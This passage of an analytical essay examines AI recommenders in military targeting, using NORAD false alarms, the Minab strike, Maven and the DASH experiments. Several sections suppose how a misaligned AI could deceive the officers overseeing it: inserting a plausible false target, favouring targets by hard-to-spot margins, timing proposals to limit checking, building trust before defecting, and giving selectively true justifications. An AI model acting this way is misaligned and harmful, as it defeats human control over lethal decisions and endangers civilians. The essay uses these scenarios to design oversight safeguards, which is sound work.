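The check worked because some of the data did not pass through NORAD's computers. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four main command posts. Agreement between the command posts' screens was much weaker evidence, because they agreed only as a result of showing the same false data. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it was showing up in more than one place. Similarly, when two officers look at the same shared picture, neither can confirm what the other sees.

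The errors were also easy to spot. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the June 1980 warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A misaligned AI with publish permission could avoid the last two signs of error by adding one plausible launcher to the picture everyone shares. That would leave only the comparison with raw sensor data, which someone would have to think to make.

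People caught the error at Minab, but the strike went ahead. The analyst noticed the school in 2019. The targeting systems also carried warnings that some records on Iran were out of date, but senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, according to a CNN investigation relayed in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's account, cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Much of the checking would have happened beforehand, but officials said the order for a massive assault had also reduced the time for those earlier checks.

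The objection is therefore strongest for a false track that independent sensors can contradict within minutes, when the people who see it are responsible for questioning it. NORAD's staff had plenty of practice at this, with 3,703 routine conferences on odd sensor readings and similar events in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The objection is much weaker for a missing marker or an omitted report, because neither puts anything strange on the screen for people to question.

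After the false alarms, NORAD made the independent checks harder to skip. Under most conditions, duty officers at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also installed a display that let its own staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that software testing moved to a separate site. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

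Palantir responded to Minab by adding tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. They could help when a hurried officer overlooks a note that Maven can access. The 2019 note was in a system that did not feed the targeting database, and the tools would find it only if someone had connected that system to Maven.

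## Ranking targets and pairing weapons with them

Even if every label on the map is correct, the fires officer still has to decide which targets to strike and which weapons to use. A recommender is software that proposes targets and weapons. It needs only read and recommend permissions, since a person can reject anything it proposes, but it largely determines the options that person chooses from.

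### What a recommender computes

Pairing weapons with targets is an old problem in operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with allocating limited resources. In the standard version, which researchers call the static weapon-target assignment problem, the planner assigns all the weapons at once, without waiting to see what the first shots hit. The aim is to leave as little enemy value intact as possible:

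minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

- i is a type of weapon and j is a target.
- Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i that the plan sends to target j, which has to be a whole number.
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the targets, and Πᵢ means multiplying over all the types of weapon.

The plan also cannot use more weapons of any type than the force has.

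The product in the formula is the chance that a target survives. If one rocket destroys a launcher with probability 0.6, the launcher survives one rocket with probability 0.4 and two rockets with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. This assumes that the shots are independent, so that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Multiplying the survival probability by the launcher's value gives its expected surviving value.

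Planners can add further terms. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, subtracts the cost of the weapons from the value they destroy and lets the planner set a minimum probability of destruction for targets that have to be hit almost for certain.

### How one number moves a bomb

Suppose the fires officer can use one rocket (weapon A) and one aircraft bomb (weapon B) against three targets. The numbers are invented.

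| Target | Value | Chance that the rocket destroys it | Chance that the bomb destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missile launcher | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2. Radar | 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3. Fuel depot | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

There are nine ways to use both weapons, and the best sends the rocket to the launcher and the bomb to the radar. The launcher then survives with probability 0.4, the radar with probability 0.2 and the depot for certain, so the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 + 5 = 10.6. The three targets are worth 23 in total, so the expected value destroyed is 12.4.

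If someone raises the depot's value from 5 to 8, sending the bomb to the depot instead of the radar gives 10 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.9 = 13.2. This is more than the 12.4 from sending it to the radar, so the program moves the bomb. The program switches at a depot value of about 7.1, where 0.9 times that value equals the 6.4 that the bomb would gain against the radar.

If the depot is worth only 5, the new plan destroys an expected 10.5 points of target value, about 15 percent less than the original plan, and the radar keeps working. But the officer sees a rocket with a 60 percent chance against the launcher and a bomb with a 90 percent chance against the depot, the highest chance of success in the table. To find the problem, the officer would have to ask why a fuel depot is scored as highly as a radar.

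The same thing can happen when all the values are right. If someone uses Norkin's extra rule to require an 85 percent chance of destroying the depot, the rocket alone is not enough and the bomb has to go there. If someone sets the bomb's cost above 6.4, the program leaves it on the aircraft because no target offers a large enough gain. If someone lowers the bomb's estimated chance of destroying the radar from 0.8 to 0.55, the two weapons swap targets.

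Whoever sets the values and constraints therefore determines the plan, even though an officer who checks the pairings one at a time will probably find each one reasonable. One remedy is for the program to show the point at which its plan would change. Many officers could judge whether a depot is worth nearly as much as the radar, even if few could say whether its value should be 5 or 8.

### Who sets the values

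The formula takes the target values as given, but in a command post a person or a program has to set them. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes a series of US Air Force experiments in which the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, a written statement of what an operation should achieve. That statement might put the safety of a river crossing above everything else, but it will not assign numerical values to individual targets, such as 8 points for a radar and 5 for a fuel depot.

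If a language model turns that statement into numbers, the model sets the values. It can do this with only read and recommend permission, because it uses the numbers in its own calculation without editing the targeting database. A reviewer who checked only who could edit the database would miss that the model sets the values.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI agents for the Brazilian armed forces, suggests that commanders define the criteria in advance. These could include how critical a target is, how long the opportunity will last and which weapons are available. The model would have less freedom, but it might still decide how critical the depot is.

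Target values matter even more when no central computer makes the plan. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which units bid for targets and settle conflicts among themselves. Two of the four researchers work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Each unit knows the costs and kill probabilities of its own weapons but not those of other units. At the outset, all units share only an identifier and a value for each target. Changing one value could redirect weapons across the whole force, and no unit would have enough data to recompute the plan and see why.

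### Plans too large to check by hand

An officer could work through nine plans on paper, but with 20 single weapons and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ plans. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Many practical cases are still manageable. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2004), Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues found the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for up to 200 of each within seconds.

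Programs often save time by accepting a good plan instead of the best one. A common shortcut is to choose the pairing with the largest gain, then the next largest, and so on until the weapons run out. This finds the best plan in the example, but not if the bomb's chance against the radar drops to 0.55. The program then sends the rocket to the launcher first and the bomb to the depot second, for a total expected gain of 10.5. Sending the bomb to the launcher and the rocket to the radar would give 10.6.

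The loss here is tiny, but it makes oversight harder. If a program that works as intended often falls slightly short of the best plan, a small shortfall is no evidence of a problem. A misaligned AI could favour certain targets with a similarly small loss, and a reviewer who measured only the quality of its plans might not notice. The reviewer would have to look for a pattern in the targets that lost out.

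### Maven and Agent Network

According to Tom's Hardware, Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target. Users compare time, distance and fuel figures, which describe how a weapon gets to the target but not how important the target is. An officer could use them to confirm that an aircraft can reach a launcher, but not to find out why the launcher was ranked above a radar. Public descriptions of Maven don't include the ranking formula, so it is unclear whether it uses target values or kill probabilities.

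The volume of recommendations is easier to establish, though only roughly. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth, then NGA's director, claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour evenly, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from different settings, so this calculation shows only the rough scale of the work.

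Maven's language models can also make recommendations. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. Reviewers may have no formula to inspect behind such a recommendation. The values and constraints may be implicit in how the model weighs the text it has processed.

Ukraine's best-known battlefield programs show that targeting software doesn't have to rank anything. Delta is essentially a shared map. Artillery crews use the tablet app Kropyva to plot targets and calculate where to aim once a person has chosen a target.

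The Pentagon went further in June 2026 with Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project.

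According to the Pentagon, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Its agents would therefore have read and recommend permissions but not task permission. They still select what to present, and because they scan continuously, they can raise a target that no officer has asked about. The description of the project, or at least its emphasis, has also changed. Tom's Hardware summarised its purpose in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as "AI-driven kill chain execution", which sounds broader than presenting options.

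It is debatable whether such agents can do the calculation reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that language models perform a limited number of operations for each piece of text they produce and therefore cannot reliably solve tasks that need more. Large pairing problems seem to be such tasks. However, an agent can have an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The model would then mainly choose the values and constraints, which is the more influential part of the job.

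A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The most detailed public evidence on the quality of such recommendations comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each experiment, several companies and a military software team build prototype tools, and military staff use them on simulated battle problems in Las Vegas.

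The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

DASH 2 tested weapon-target pairing in the summer of 2025. Seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Even at ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to check one company's output.

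The Air Force said the tools were about as accurate as people, but only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of 300 options for a problem would be invalid. The Air Force estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the AI tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the AI plans would not work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later tools to make fewer errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with an enthusiastic Air Force press release from a few days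 earlier.

The speed figures also depend heavily on what is counted. The tools were 400 times faster than people per plan by Claude's numbers, while Collins reports that the Air Force found them 16 times faster at making recommendations. Neither figure is a dependable estimate for a real command post.

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved from single pairings to complete courses of action, with routes, timing and supporting aircraft. American, British and Canadian personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people needed about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs).

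The gap between 48 and 97 percent probably overstates the AI tools' advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Nobody could use the classified systems and data they normally worked with. The 97 percent figure is also for the best tool, not a typical one, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

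The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. DASH 3 was therefore only a limited test for the weather-related mistakes that Claude had described after DASH 2.

How the best tool got its score matters as much as the score. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets listing each weapon's chance of defeating particular targets. The company behind the best tool had put all the data in a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its algorithm. This preparation was sensible, and there is no suggestion that the company skewed anything. But its developers were handling the inputs that determine where the bomb goes in the worked example, and an officer who reviewed only the finished plans would not see that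 work.

### Chains of recommenders

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the tools in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three functions that run in sequence. The first recommends actions the force could take against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that suit each of those actions. The third adds the support that each ranked pairing would need, to make complete plans.

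One participant said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. His estimate comes from an event where developers adjusted the tools to users' requests. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026), Ohlund says that early results pointed to faster decisions and more options, but that the analysis was still under way.

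Ohlund wants to give the right commander "the highest quality menu of decisions". He compares the software's job to that of a good staff officer, who prepares options for a general without the authority to carry them out. Staff officers have always influenced commanders this way, so software that recommends options is not a new kind of influence. But asking a second staff officer for another view is less useful to a general if both officers get their options from the same program.

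A misaligned AI with only recommend permission would also be limited to plans that officers find acceptable, but those plans can differ widely in value. In the worked example, every pairing has at least an even chance of success, so an officer who rejected only poor shots would accept any of the nine plans, even though their expected values range from 4.75 to 12.4.

### The order of the options

With 300 options for one problem, an officer will read the first few and ignore most of the rest. The order of the options can change the result even when the officer reads the whole list and thinks about each target.

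An officer might work down a list of targets and give each one the best weapon still available. With the original values, where the depot is worth 5, a list that runs launcher, radar, depot gives the rocket to the launcher and the bomb to the radar, for a value of 12.4. If the depot comes first, it gets the bomb, the launcher gets the rocket, and nothing is left for the radar. The value then falls to 10.5, even though every number on the screen is correct in both cases.

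This kind of influence is relatively easy to detect, because the radar is still on the list and the officer can sort the targets by value. Software could also plan for all the targets together before showing any, so that approving the first one does not use up a weapon that is needed more for another target.

### Options that never appear

If the recommender leaves the radar off the list, the officer gets the same plan, with the rocket assigned to the launcher and the bomb to the depot. Sorting the list no longer helps, and rerunning the formula would confirm that this is the best plan for the two targets on the screen.

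In a chain like MASH, an early omission carries through to the end. Suppose the force could strike the launcher, jam its communications or keep watching it to find out where it reloads. If the first program lists only striking and jamming, the second won't look for a drone to watch the launcher, and the third won't build a plan around watching it. The commander receives several detailed plans, but none includes that option.

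Even a modest problem of pairing weapons with targets has more possible plans than anyone could read, so every useful recommender leaves out almost all of them. A command would gain little by requiring the software to show every plan, but the software could list the targets it considered and rejected, with the rule that excluded each one. That list can be short enough to read.

Another check is to run two recommenders and compare their lists. This may be practical, since the Air Force Research Laboratory has built software that lets competing companies' tools run in one environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. If only one tool lists the radar, someone can ask why. But both tools would miss the radar if they took their targets from a shared picture that omitted it.

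### True reasons for a bad plan

A recommender can also influence the decision through the reasons it gives. At the original values, the worst of the nine plans sends both weapons to the fuel depot. It destroys an expected value of only 4.75 and leaves the launcher and the radar untouched. But the depot has a 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, chance of surviving both weapons, so a language model could accurately describe the plan as having a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, higher than the weapons could achieve against any other single target.

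Braga and colleagues would require every recommendation to include a justification that an officer can trace to its sources. This would expose an invented fact or probability, but not the problem here. The 95 percent follows correctly from the data, so the officer could trace it without learning what the plan leaves standing.

A fixed format for every plan would help more. If the model had to show the expected value destroyed, the targets left alone and the best alternative use of each weapon, the officer would see 4.75 beside 12.4 whatever the accompanying text emphasised. The comparison would be only as reliable as the target values used to calculate it, so the officer would also need to see where those values came from.

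## When human approval is a real check

Showing an officer the value of each plan helps only if the officer has the time and knowledge to use that information. An approval step lets a person reject a proposal, but whether they would reject a bad one depends on what they know when it arrives. Economists have modelled this problem for bosses and subordinates, and their model gives a rough way to estimate how many decisions a recommender effectively makes.

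### The share of decisions a subordinate makes

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects or none. The superior has formal authority and can always overrule the subordinate, but the subordinate has real authority whenever the superior approves a proposal without knowing enough to judge it.

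At first, neither the superior nor the subordinate knows which projects are good. The superior investigates and learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

An informed superior chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. An uninformed superior won't pick a project herself, because some projects would do serious damage, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

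In the command post, the fires officer is the superior and the targeting assistant is the subordinate. The following outcomes use invented values of E = 0.1 and e = 0.95.

| Situation | Result | Formula | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer is informed | The officer's own choice | E | 10% |
| Only the assistant is informed | The assistant's proposal | (1 − E)e | 85.5% |
| Neither is informed | No strike | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 4.5% |

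The assistant's proposal determines the outcome in about 86 percent of cases, even though the officer could have rejected every one. Doubling the officer's chance of being informed from 10 to 20 percent only reduces that share to 76 percent. The officer would have to be informed in more than 47 percent of cases to bring it below half.

This matters only when the officer and the AI would choose differently. Aghion and Tirole use a "congruence" parameter, α, which in the simplest version of their model is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, then in about 9 percent of all cases the officer approves something an informed officer would have replaced.

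The model also shows why a sensible superior may check very little. If B is her gain from her favourite project, her expected payoff is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating

Each small increase in E is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her, before costs. With α at 0.9, checking is worth 0.55B when the assistant is informed half the time, but only 0.145B when it is informed 95 percent of the time. Improving the assistant in this way removes almost three quarters of the benefit of checking. An officer who checks less as the software improves may be using her limited time where it seems to help most.

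### An AI recommender as the subordinate

Aghion and Tirole's model fits a busy command post well. They find that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded, because the superior has less attention for each decision, and when a decision is urgent. If a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, every minute spent checking leaves less time to strike it.

Urgency also gives a subordinate a reason to delay proposals. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate who favors a project the superior would not choose might propose it late, to leave her less time to investigate. She might then treat a late proposal as suspicious. A misaligned AI could use the same tactic by not proposing a target until it was about to move out of range. In a fast campaign, many honest proposals would also arrive late, so the officer could infer little from lateness.

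Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI recommenders less well where it relies on the subordinate's motivation. They conclude that some overload is good for an organisation, because subordinates investigate harder when their boss rarely overrules them. A recommender does not investigate harder when officers are too busy to reject its proposals. An overloaded command would therefore lose control without gaining the extra effort that makes overload worthwhile in a company.

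Their uninformed subordinate also admits ignorance and proposes nothing, while a language model may produce a ranking anyway. If the assistant always made a proposal and the officer could not tell which ones had no basis, its share would rise from 85.5 to 90 percent, and the extra 4.5 points would be proposals with no useful basis.

A larger difference is the harm that a bad proposal can do. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the subordinate's favourite project gives the superior at least some benefit, so approving it unseen is better than doing nothing. A strike on a school is much worse than no strike. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, approving unseen makes sense only if more than 90 percent of proposals are right. An officer who weighs this harm should leave more targets alone than the basic model predicts.

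But the officer has to estimate that percentage from the assistant's past proposals, whereas the superior in the model knows α. A misaligned AI could make good proposals for months and depart from the officer's aims only in the few cases that mattered to it. The officer would then check those cases less carefully because of the AI's good record.

Being informed also requires knowing the alternatives to the target on the screen. In the model, an informed superior knows the payoffs of every project, including those the subordinate left out. An officer who confirms that a truck is a launcher may still not know that a radar would have been a better target.

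### An experiment with West Point cadets

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, rejecting good automated advice, is called algorithm aversion.

The most relevant experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025, while the public sample came from a 2022 survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

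Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then did five easier and five harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after they had given their own, which they could then keep or change. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

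| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the descriptive statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the discussion of results | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of rates for changed answers without explaining why. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers much less often.

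The 3.9 percent figure makes the cadets look safer than they were, because it seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The paper counts 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Even these rates probably include people whose first answer was already wrong and who didn't need to switch.

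The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets' 229 rejections would mean they rejected it almost nine times in ten. The rate is probably so high because the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. If so, the count is a poor measure of algorithm aversion, and the finding that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias is unreliable.

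The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. They may be right, but in the experiment the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. A label saying that a system is well tested could therefore lead a careful officer to approve a bad proposal.

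It is also hard to say why the cadets did better. They had more training, but they knew more about AI too, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The public's practice score was barely above guessing, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment, although the adjusted results take this into account. The cadets were volunteers from one academy and had not yet served as officers.

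For command software, the order of events matters more than any of this. The cadets identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, but an officer who opens a proposal in Maven sees the target and weapon already chosen and may never form a separate judgment. The experiment also did not test whether people miss something because the software gives no warning, as may have happened at Minab.

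The public sample comes from a larger study of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues summarise its results on automation bias as resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an officer trust it too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that better subordinates get less checking.

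Little comparable evidence exists on serving officers. Paul Lushenko has run surveys of US military members' attitudes to AI, but these do not show what an officer would do with a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating it with mid-career and senior officers.

### Time for each approval

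The time available for each approval limits what an officer can learn about a recommendation. At Maven's claimed rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, 20 reviewers sharing the work would have at most 72 seconds for each one, and a single approver would have at most 3.6 seconds. These limits are calculated from the claimed rate, not from observations of how anyone worked.

The figure of 1,000 began as a goal for people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Whitworth's later claim was instead about how many recommendations the software could generate.

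Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that AI could turn processes of hours or days into seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He gave no number of decisions per hour, so his statement does not support the suggestion in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* that he confirmed the military had reached the goal.

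US forces struck targets much more slowly than Maven's claimed rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour. They struck over 1,000 targets on the first day and, after three weeks, 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven could have produced 24,000 recommendations a day at the claimed rate, so even the first day's strikes would equal only about 4 percent of that number. Either the software ran far below that rate or something filtered out most of its recommendations.

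How much time this pace left for each approval depends on the number of approvers. If one person had approved every strike on the first day, they would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty people on duty around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each. Nobody can infer from the total that the approvers acted as a rubber stamp without knowing how many there were and how many targets they had reviewed before the war. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some critics believe they did. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the war.

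CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgment. The best support for this is a remark by Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a case that took 100 minutes would include three minutes of analysis. Software that cut the total to ten minutes could still leave those three minutes for analysis.

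However, an unnamed NGA official credited language models with a further fivefold increase in speed, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. If the two multiply, only two minutes remain, so the analysis must have become shorter unless software took over part of it. These numbers are only illustrative, because Cukor was giving a rough impression rather than the result of a time study. Faster data collection can leave judgment intact, but further gains must eventually reduce the time for thinking.

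An approval may also cover less than it seems to. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves only the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. An officer who approves the launcher as a target this way has not necessarily approved using the only available bomb on it.

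### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approvals is that people had only seconds to decide on each target recommended by Lavender, a program that Israel's military used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. The claim comes from early reports.

Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They address the matter only in a footnote, and one newspaper's reporting is not enough to settle how long approvals took.

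The two accounts are also compatible. A commander could accept a low level of confidence, and officers could also approve each target quickly. Suppose a rule allows strikes on anyone whom a program rates as at least 80 percent likely to be a combatant, and the ratings are accurate. Up to 200 of every 1,000 approved targets could then be non-combatants, compared with at most 50 under a 95 percent rule. If officers only confirm that the rating meets the rule, spending an hour on each target would not reduce these errors.

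In that case the important decision was the commander's choice of threshold. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures. If a command tells its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the command's decision and not from the operator's psychology.

### Designing an approval step

One could reply that poor approval procedures are a design problem with known solutions. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose four conditions for human authority over a model's output. People must be able to reject the output without disrupting the workflow, and to trace the model, data and rules behind it. Difficult or high-consequence cases must go to a higher level of review, and no output may trigger a strike by itself. Wei and Shu are mainly concerned with a military's dependence on AI companies,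 and they argue for this design but do not test it.

The ban on self-execution is the easiest to enforce, for instance with the manual setting in Palantir's tools. It is valuable because rejecting a proposal is easy before launch and may be impossible afterwards. Aghion and Tirole show that when reversing a project is costly, a superior lets bad choices stand if they do less harm than reversing them would cost. But requiring a click does not make the officer better informed, so E, the probability that the officer is informed, could still be 0.1.

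The right to reject has a similar limit. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

The *Vincennes* crew could dispute the system's output, and did, with disastrous results. The model assumes that a superior either learns the truth or knows that she has learned nothing, so it doesn't cover a crew that is confident and wrong. A command that encouraged its officers to reject more proposals, without giving them better information or more time, could make more errors of this kind.

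Traceable evidence informs the decision better. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the superior can verify at once, from "soft" information, which is only a suggestion. When the evidence is hard and some projects would harm the superior, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled those projects out, even if she is uninformed herself. The fires officer could likewise require a dated image and a recent record of the building's use before approving any strike. The officer could insist on evidence that the proposed target is not a school without knowing which target is best. The evidence would have to come from a source that the recommender cannot edit.

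Sending difficult cases to more senior reviewers can also allow more time for the cases that need it most. If 50 of 1,000 proposals an hour went to a group of 20 reviewers who did nothing else, they would have 24 minutes for each. Choosing those 50 is difficult. If the recommender rates how difficult or dangerous each case is, a misaligned AI could mark proposals that serve its own goals as routine. It would be safer to use a separate program, or simple rules about distance from schools and hospitals. The other 950 proposals would still need reviewers of their own.

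A command could instead limit how many proposals reach its staff. If it allotted ten minutes to each target, 20 reviewers could handle 120 an hour, and the software would have to hold back the rest. This would give up some of the speed the military bought the software for, and it would make the recommender's selection of those 120 more important.

Adding a second approver has a limited effect. If two officers each have an independent 10 percent chance of being informed, at least one is informed 19 percent of the time, and the assistant's share falls from 86 to 77 percent. But Aghion and Tirole find that when several superiors share the benefit of a project, each has less reason to investigate. If each officer checked half as often because of the other, the assistant's share would return to about 86 percent.

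Breaking Defense reports that Stanley told a conference he wants humans and machines to catch each other's mistakes. To find out whether they do, Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its proposals. A low override rate could mean that the proposals are good or that officers aren't reading them. Aghion and Tirole write that subordinates may stop proposing what they expect their superior to reject, which would also keep the rate low.

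A better test would mix deliberately wrong proposals into an exercise and count how many the officers catch, much as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets. The 18th Airborne Corps already runs regular checkups called "1,000 decisions an hour", which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes as a response to inaccuracies in the Corps's AI. Planting errors in these checkups could show how the catch rate changes when officers have less time for each decision. Some of the planted errors should involve proposing plausible targets while leaving a better alternative off the list, because an officer who catches every mislabelled crane might still approve those.

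## Direct tasking of sensors, platforms and fires

An AI component with task permission over a rocket battery can send it a fire mission without waiting for an officer's approval, while the same permission over a camera only lets the component change what people see. The effect of task permission therefore depends on who or what receives the message, and on what at the receiving end could still stop the message from being acted on.

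### Pointing sensors

Automated cueing uses radar detections to point a camera. A ground radar can scan a whole valley but often can't distinguish a truck from a tractor, while a camera can, but covers only a small part of the valley at a time. When the radar detects something moving, software creates a task with the object's position, and the camera turns towards it. The image then shows whether the object deserves attention.

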